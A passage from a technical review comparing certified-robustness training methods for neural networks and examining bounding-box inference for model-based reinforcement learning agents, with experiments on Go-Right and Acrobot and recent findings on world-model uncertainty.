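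| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images for any teacher within 1,000 seconds per image. However, the teachers resisted attacks about as well as the students. For changes of up to 8/255, a strong attack left the teacher with 42.0% accuracy and the student with 36.7%. The student has a provable guarantee for nearly all of its 36.7%, but its ordinary accuracy is about 20 points lower than the teacher's.

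A method's ordinary and certified accuracies depend on how much weight the researcher gives to each. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare methods by their Pareto fronts, the sets of networks for which neither accuracy can be improved without lowering the other. They tuned each method with an automated search of 300 training runs per benchmark and certified the best networks with α,β-CROWN. The table below compares one network from each front with the figures from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev that tuned the methods in a common code library. Each entry gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent.

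| Method and tuning | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, CTBench | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| IBP, retuned | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP, CTBench | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR, CTBench | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
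| SABR, retuned | 80.2 / 64.4 | 56.1 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP, CTBench | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

Tuning often mattered as much as the choice of method. For CROWN-IBP on the smaller input changes, tuning added almost 9 points of ordinary accuracy and 4 points of certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, the retuned MTL-IBP has a certified accuracy 2.5 points above the highest that Melis and colleagues report among the methods they compare, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. Gradually shifting from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss turned out to be important for both IBP and CROWN-IBP, although later researchers had dropped this step.

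For changes of up to 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly improved since 2018, when Gowal and colleagues reached 32%. The retuned IBP reaches 35.4%, and the newer methods reach between 34% and 36% but mainly offer higher ordinary accuracy. Melis and colleagues list 40.4% certified and 54.8% ordinary accuracy for SortNet, whose architecture ensures that no output can change by more than the largest change in any input. The stagnation therefore concerns ReLU networks trained with IBP, and is not a general limit on certified accuracy.

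Small differences in the table mean little. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds, the standard deviation was as high as 0.5 points, about the same as AD-CERT's lead over the retuned MTL-IBP on the smaller changes. The figures also overstate how well the networks would do on new images, because Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing the training settings by their results on the test images. When they chose the settings on separate images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse.

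## What loose bounds cost an agent that plans with a learned model

A planning agent with loose bounds ignores predictions that were good enough to use. Talvitie and colleagues studied this problem with the agent introduced earlier, which simulates a box of possible states and gives little weight to futures whose possible values span a wide range. They call the method bounding-box inference.

### Learning from several horizons at once

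The agent keeps an estimate $\hat q(s,a)$ of the total reward it will collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$. After a real step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ with reward $r_{t+1}$, the agent computes a fresh estimate, called a target, and moves $\hat q(s_t,a_t)$ part of the way towards it. The simplest target needs no model:

$$\rho_1=r_{t+1}+\gamma\max_a\hat q(s_{t+1},a).$$

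An agent that uses only this target is doing Q-learning. With a model, the agent can simulate further steps from $s_{t+1}$, add up the predicted rewards $\hat r$, and consult $\hat q$ only at the last simulated state:

$$\rho_i=r_{t+1}+\sum_{j=2}^{i}\gamma^{j-1}\hat r_{t+j}+\gamma^i\max_a\hat q(\hat s_{t+i},a).$$

A longer horizon $i$ brings distant rewards into the estimate sooner, but it also brings in more of the model's errors. The agent therefore moves towards a weighted average of the targets, with weights

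$$w_i=\frac{e^{-u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-u_j/\tau}},$$

where $u_i$ is the uncertainty of target $i$ and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. The one-step target uses no prediction, so $u_1=0$. For three targets with uncertainties 0, 0.5 and 2, the weights are:

| Temperature | $u=0$ | $u=0.5$ | $u=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |

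At a high temperature the agent trusts all horizons almost equally, and at a low one it falls back on Q-learning.

### Rolling the box forward

The simulation starts at the real state $s_{t+1}$, a box of width zero. At each simulated step, the agent bounds $\hat q$ for every action on the current box, works out which actions it might choose there, and bounds the next state and the reward over all states in the box and all of those actions. The bounds on the next state form the next box.

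The agent would choose the action with the highest $\hat q$, the greedy action, but this can differ from one state in the box to another. Suppose the bounds on $\hat q$ are $[4,7]$ for going right, $[2,5]$ for going left and $[0,3]$ for waiting. Going right is worth at least 4 in every state of the box, so the greedy action is too. Waiting is never worth more than 3, so it can't be greedy anywhere. Going left might be, so the agent keeps both left and right. In general, with $\underline q$ and $\overline q$ for the lower and upper bounds, it computes

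$$\underline v=\max_a\underline q(a),\qquad \overline v=\max_a\overline q(a),$$

and keeps every action with $\overline q(a)\ge\underline v$. The value of acting greedily lies in $[\underline v,\overline v]$, here $[4,7]$.

This test never drops an action that is greedy somewhere in the box, but it can keep one that is greedy nowhere. For example, if going right is always worth 1 more than going left, and both values vary by more than 1 across the box, their ranges overlap and the agent keeps both actions. Bounding the difference between the two values would avoid this, as it did for class scores. Keeping an unnecessary action can widen the next box and every box after it.

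The upper end of the target range is

$$\overline\rho_i=r_{t+1}+\sum_{j=2}^{i}\gamma^{j-1}\,\overline r_{t+j}+\gamma^i\,\overline v_{t+i},$$

the lower end has the same form, and $u_i$ is the distance between them. (The paper prints $\gamma^{t+i}$ in the last term, which must be a slip, since its formula for a single simulated future has the correct power.)

The box is used only to compute the weights. The targets come from an ordinary simulation with a model that predicts one next state, so a loose bound adds no error to them. It also does not matter if every range is too wide by the same factor, because tripling $\tau$ and all the $u_i$ leaves the weights unchanged, and Talvitie and colleagues tuned $\tau$ separately for each agent. Looseness does harm when it is uneven, so that a good prediction gets as wide a range as a bad one.

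### Estimating outcome bounds

The bounds on $\hat q$ are output bounds, but the next state and the reward need outcome bounds, which also cover the model's errors. For a linear model, Talvitie and colleagues suggest storing the extreme errors recorded so far and adding them to the output bound. If the courier firm's parcels have arrived at most 6 minutes later and 3 minutes earlier than predicted, the output bound of $[14,22.5]$ minutes becomes an outcome bound of $[11,28.5]$. The firm could also keep separate records for different kinds of trip. In a regression tree, each leaf can store the smallest and largest outcomes recorded there, and the usual recursion combines them.

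For neural networks, they trained two extra outputs to predict the 5% and 95% quantiles, the values that the outcome stays below in 5% and 95% of cases. The loss for the 95% output weights errors 19 times as heavily when the prediction is too low as when it is too high, which pushes the output up until only 5% of outcomes exceed it. Layer-by-layer bounds then give the highest value of the upper quantile and the lowest value of the lower quantile on the box.

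These outcome bounds are estimates, even when the interval arithmetic around them is sound. If errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the next error falls outside the range of the previous $n$ with probability $2/(n+1)$, or 2% after 99 errors, because each of the $n+1$ errors is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest. The quantiles leave out 10% of outcomes even if the network has learned them perfectly, so ten independent variables would all stay within their limits only 35% of the time.

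*Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability* (2024) uses the largest error among sampled trajectories as an upper bound on the model's error. The paper states that this is an assumption, and its guarantee depends on it.

If the error limits hold for every state in every box, the whole simulation is sound. The real next state equals the model's prediction plus an error within the limits, so it lies in the next box, and the same argument applies at each later step.

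### Go-Right with two lights

Go-Right is the hallway problem from earlier, with eleven positions. Each move to the right gives a reward of −1, and each move to the left gives 0. A status light changes between three intensities. If the agent reaches the far end just as the light reaches full intensity, every further move to the right gives a reward of 3. With $\gamma=0.9$, the ten moves to the far end contribute about −6.5 to the discounted return, and the rewards of 3 from then on contribute about 10.5, so going right can return up to 3.9. An agent that never discovers this stays on the left and gets a return of 0.

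The next intensity of the status light depends on its last two intensities, but the model's input includes only the current one, so the light appears random given that input, however much data the model is trained on. The missing input also limits ensembles, which measure uncertainty by the disagreement among several trained models, because with enough data all the models may agree on the same wrong prediction.

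Talvitie and colleagues collected data with random actions, simulated up to a horizon of 5, and ran 50 trials of each agent. They compared several choices of $u_i$:

- one-step variance, which adds up the model's predicted variance for every state variable and the reward along the way;
- sampled variance, the variance of the target over 10 or 40 simulated futures;
- sampled range, the distance between the largest and smallest of those sampled targets;
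- box range, from bounding-box inference.

The first experiments used hand-coded models that made the best predictions possible from the current state. An agent that gave all horizons equal weight never learned to go right. Limiting the agent to one simulated step helped slightly, but it still failed to learn.

One-step variance prevented this failure but did no better than Q-learning. The status light is uncertain at every step, so the agent rarely used its model, even though the light hardly affects the value in most states. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) similarly found that, in a task with a key, an agent succeeded 97% of the time when its model had noise on irrelevant variables but could not pick up the key when the noise was on relevant variables. The total error was nearly the same in both cases.

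Measuring the uncertainty of the target avoids this problem. With two prize lights, sampled range did better than sampled variance, and box range did about as well as sampled range.

### Go-Right with ten lights

Having ten prize lights instead of two cuts the sampling model's chance of a win from 1 in 9 to 1 in 59,049. With ten lights, both versions of sampled variance did worse than Q-learning. Sampled range with 40 futures did better than sampled variance but still worse than Q-learning, because the samples often missed an extreme value. The box range did not change, because it does not use the probabilities.

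More samples would improve the sampled range, but they would not fix the problem with variance, which is small when a win is unlikely even if it is computed exactly. Suppose the target is 10 after a win and 0 after any other arrival. With win probability $p$, the exact variance is $100\,p(1-p)$, which is 9.9 for two lights and 0.0017 for ten, while the range is 10 in both cases.

A method could also succeed in Go-Right by overrating the right-hand end. To check for this, Talvitie and colleagues lowered $\gamma$ to 0.85, where even a certain win is worth about 1.4 less than staying on the left. Every selective agent learned to stay there.

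### Learned trees and networks

They then repeated the comparison with models that the agent learned along the way. They published learning curves without final scores, so the results are mostly about which method did better:

| Model | Two lights | Ten lights |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Box range level with sampled range, both ahead of sampled variance | Box range unaffected, sampled measures worse than Q-learning |
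| Regression trees | All three ahead of Q-learning, sampled variance slightly best | Box range ahead of Q-learning, sampled measures fail |
| Neural networks | Box range ahead of Q-learning | Box range ahead of Q-learning but weaker than with other models, sampled measures do well |

Giving the learned model the missing history was an unreliable alternative. A tree that also took the previous intensities as input could in principle predict perfectly. An agent that used its predictions at every horizon eventually did about as well as one with a perfect model when there were two lights, but it failed badly when there were ten.

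Sampling unexpectedly succeeded with neural networks. Talvitie and colleagues attribute this to an error in the networks, which mostly failed to learn that the prize lights can come on. The networks predicted either full status with all prize lights off, a rare state with a value near 0, or lower status with the lights off, a common state with a higher value. These two outcomes have probabilities of about 1/3 and 2/3, so a few samples can reveal the spread in values. The hand-coded models and trees instead predicted mixtures of lit and unlit lights. Most of these mixtures never occur, and their values were all close to the starting value, so sampling did not reveal the problem.

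### Why the network ranges were too wide

To test whether the network bounds were loose, Talvitie and colleagues took the range each learned model gave in the ten-light task and subtracted the box range of the hand-coded model. They averaged each episode's median difference over the trials. Box ranges were frequently too wide with networks but not with trees. The sampled measures frequently underestimated uncertainty with trees, which fits their failure there. They did so less with networks.

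They suspect two causes. The calculation adds up the ranges of each neuron's inputs as if the inputs were independent, and it passes loose bounds from one layer to the next. The networks had only one hidden layer, of 64 neurons, but simulating four steps passes the box through eight linear layers. The trees return their exact ranges, so they don't add this looseness.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The network ranges also include the learned quantiles, which may have been too far apart. The hand-coded reference also draws a new box at every step, so the comparison does not measure any looseness this causes in all the models.

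Tuning may have hidden part of the effect. In the ten-light task, the tuned temperature was 1 for the networks and 0.1 for the trees, as one would expect if the network ranges were wider overall. With two lights, however, it was 0.1 for both. None of the networks was trained with a penalty on wide bounds, so the comparison doesn't show how much certified training methods could help.

### Acrobot and a useless variable

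Acrobot is a simulated robot arm with two joints, only one of which has a motor. The agent loses 1 point per step until it swings the tip up to the height of the upper joint. Here the agent acts on what it has learned so far, so bad planning also affects the data it collects. A variant called Distractrobot adds a variable that takes a new random value at every step and has no effect on the arm.

The agent's value function is linear over a tile coding. Some tilings ignore some of the variables, following Sutton (1996). The paper gives totals of 60 tilings for Acrobot and 140 for Distractrobot, but the groups it lists add up to 48 and 100. The agent bounds each tiling's contribution with the one-hot rule.

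The one-hot rule matters most for the useless variable, because a box of possible next states has to span nearly all of that variable's range. Suppose a tiling divides only this variable, into seven tiles, and the agent has correctly learned a weight of −2 for each. The one-hot rule gives a contribution of exactly −2, while a box around the seven indicators gives $[-14,0]$. In the paper's list, 60 of the 100 tilings in Distractrobot include the useless variable. Talvitie and colleagues report no run without the one-hot rule, so its effect on learning is unknown.

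The models were deliberately crude, with at most 100 leaves per tree or 8 hidden neurons per network. Agents that weighted all horizons equally did worse than Q-learning. With either kind of model, box range did about as well as Q-learning in Acrobot itself, so planning with it brought little benefit. One-step variance did best with trees, for reasons that remain unclear. With networks, sampled variance learned fastest and sampled range fell behind.

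In Distractrobot, agents using box range learned faster than Q-learning with both neural network and tree models. The range-based measures did clearly better than the variance-based ones with networks, but sampled variance was slightly ahead early on with trees.

Talvitie and colleagues count three of these four experiments as support, because the fastest learner in each used a range, measured the uncertainty of the target, or both. That is weak evidence, since every selective method they tested except one-step variance does at least one of these. Box ranges avoided the planning failures in every experiment, which is better evidence for them.

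### The case for ranges that are too wide

They argue for erring on the wide side because too much caution at worst leaves the model unused, while false confidence can ruin what the agent learns. This holds for their agent because, as the ranges grow, the weights move to the one-step target and the agent becomes a Q-learner, which can still solve Go-Right. The Q-learner learned much more slowly there than the agent did with a perfect model, and it wasted more moves. The extra moves matter little in a simulated hallway, but a physical robot would have to make them in the real world.

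The argument is weaker for a robot that chooses every action by searching imagined futures, because ignoring the model leaves it without a plan. The robot needs another response to a wide range, such as slowing down or asking for help. Recent methods offer intermediate options. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks the accumulated error and stops a simulation when it becomes too large. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) multiplies a trust score along each imagined trajectory and uses the result to weight returns and guide actions. This cut the steps to the goal from 362 to 190 in one navigation task. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) presents a method that certifies when a model is good enough for planning and otherwise recommends where to explore, reweight the training data or simulate more.

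Long simulations also call for caution on theoretical grounds. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, on large sets of policies, a model whose ranking differs from the true one will almost always rank some policy above one that is really better. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a relaxed form of this error cannot occur. Box ranges tend to grow with the horizon, so using them to weight simulations usually gives shorter ones more weight, without a fixed cut-off.

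### Model uncertainty as a warning signal in 2026

*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) suggests that narrow uncertainty estimates can be badly wrong. It tested disagreement among three models as a measure of uncertainty in predicting how a simulated block moves when pushed. Disagreement ranked the errors fairly well one step ahead, with a correlation of 0.56, but the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step. When the floor became slippery, the error grew to 2.8 times its normal size while disagreement fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which did not affect the block, raised disagreement by 13%. The test covers one task and three lightly trained models.

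*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a related fault in models that simulate in a compressed representation of camera images. Simulations that began in unfamiliar states drifted towards familiar ones, so disagreement dropped while the true error kept growing. The models also overestimated rewards. By contrast, disagreement in Khan and Šiljak's models kept rising over 50 steps.

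Other results are more favourable, at least close to the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and error for situations like those in training, but an inconclusive 0.027 for random behaviour. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports that disagreement in a robot model correlated with error even within a single simulation, at 0.42, compared with 0.61 across pooled simulations.

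Bounding-box inference has an advantage over one-step disagreement because the box carries uncertainty from earlier steps forward. If the error limits hold throughout the box, the real state stays inside it even after a drift towards familiar states. But the slippery floor would at first mislead this method too, since the recorded errors come from the dry floor. Khan and Šiljak found that the measured one-step prediction error roughly doubled on the slippery floor. Limits set by the most extreme recorded errors would widen after the first unusually large error and stay wide until the agent discarded old data, even if the floor soon dried.

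Long simulations through a recurrent network could also make the box too wide to be useful. In the trained LSTMs and GRUs that Xie and Alanwar measured, the interval calculation widened the box by a factor of at least 1.17 per step. Over the 50 steps that Berger and colleagues simulated, that would multiply the width by about 2,600. Berger and colleagues used a different kind of model, so this is only a rough indication, but a box that wide would prevent almost all planning.

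Even an accurate estimate of uncertainty does not measure danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) added a penalty for model uncertainty to a planner that steers a simulated robot between obstacles, and collisions rose from 26% to 34% of episodes. The rise may be chance, since it is only about 1.75 standard errors if the two sets of 200 episodes are treated as independent, but there is no sign that the penalty helped. Uncertainty was only weakly correlated with closeness to an obstacle (0.11), and the correlation was slightly negative near moving obstacles, which are easy to predict once the robot has seen them. Penalising closeness to obstacles cut collisions to 1%. Wang limits the conclusion to tasks with hidden information and abrupt costs, and expects uncertainty penalties to work better elsewhere.

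This result counts against using the width of a box range as a safety penalty. If the reward includes a large loss for a collision, the lower end of the value range is a more useful basis for the penalty, because it can reveal a possible collision even when the range is narrow. The result does not count directly against the method of Talvitie and colleagues, which uses uncertainty to decide how much to learn from a simulation.
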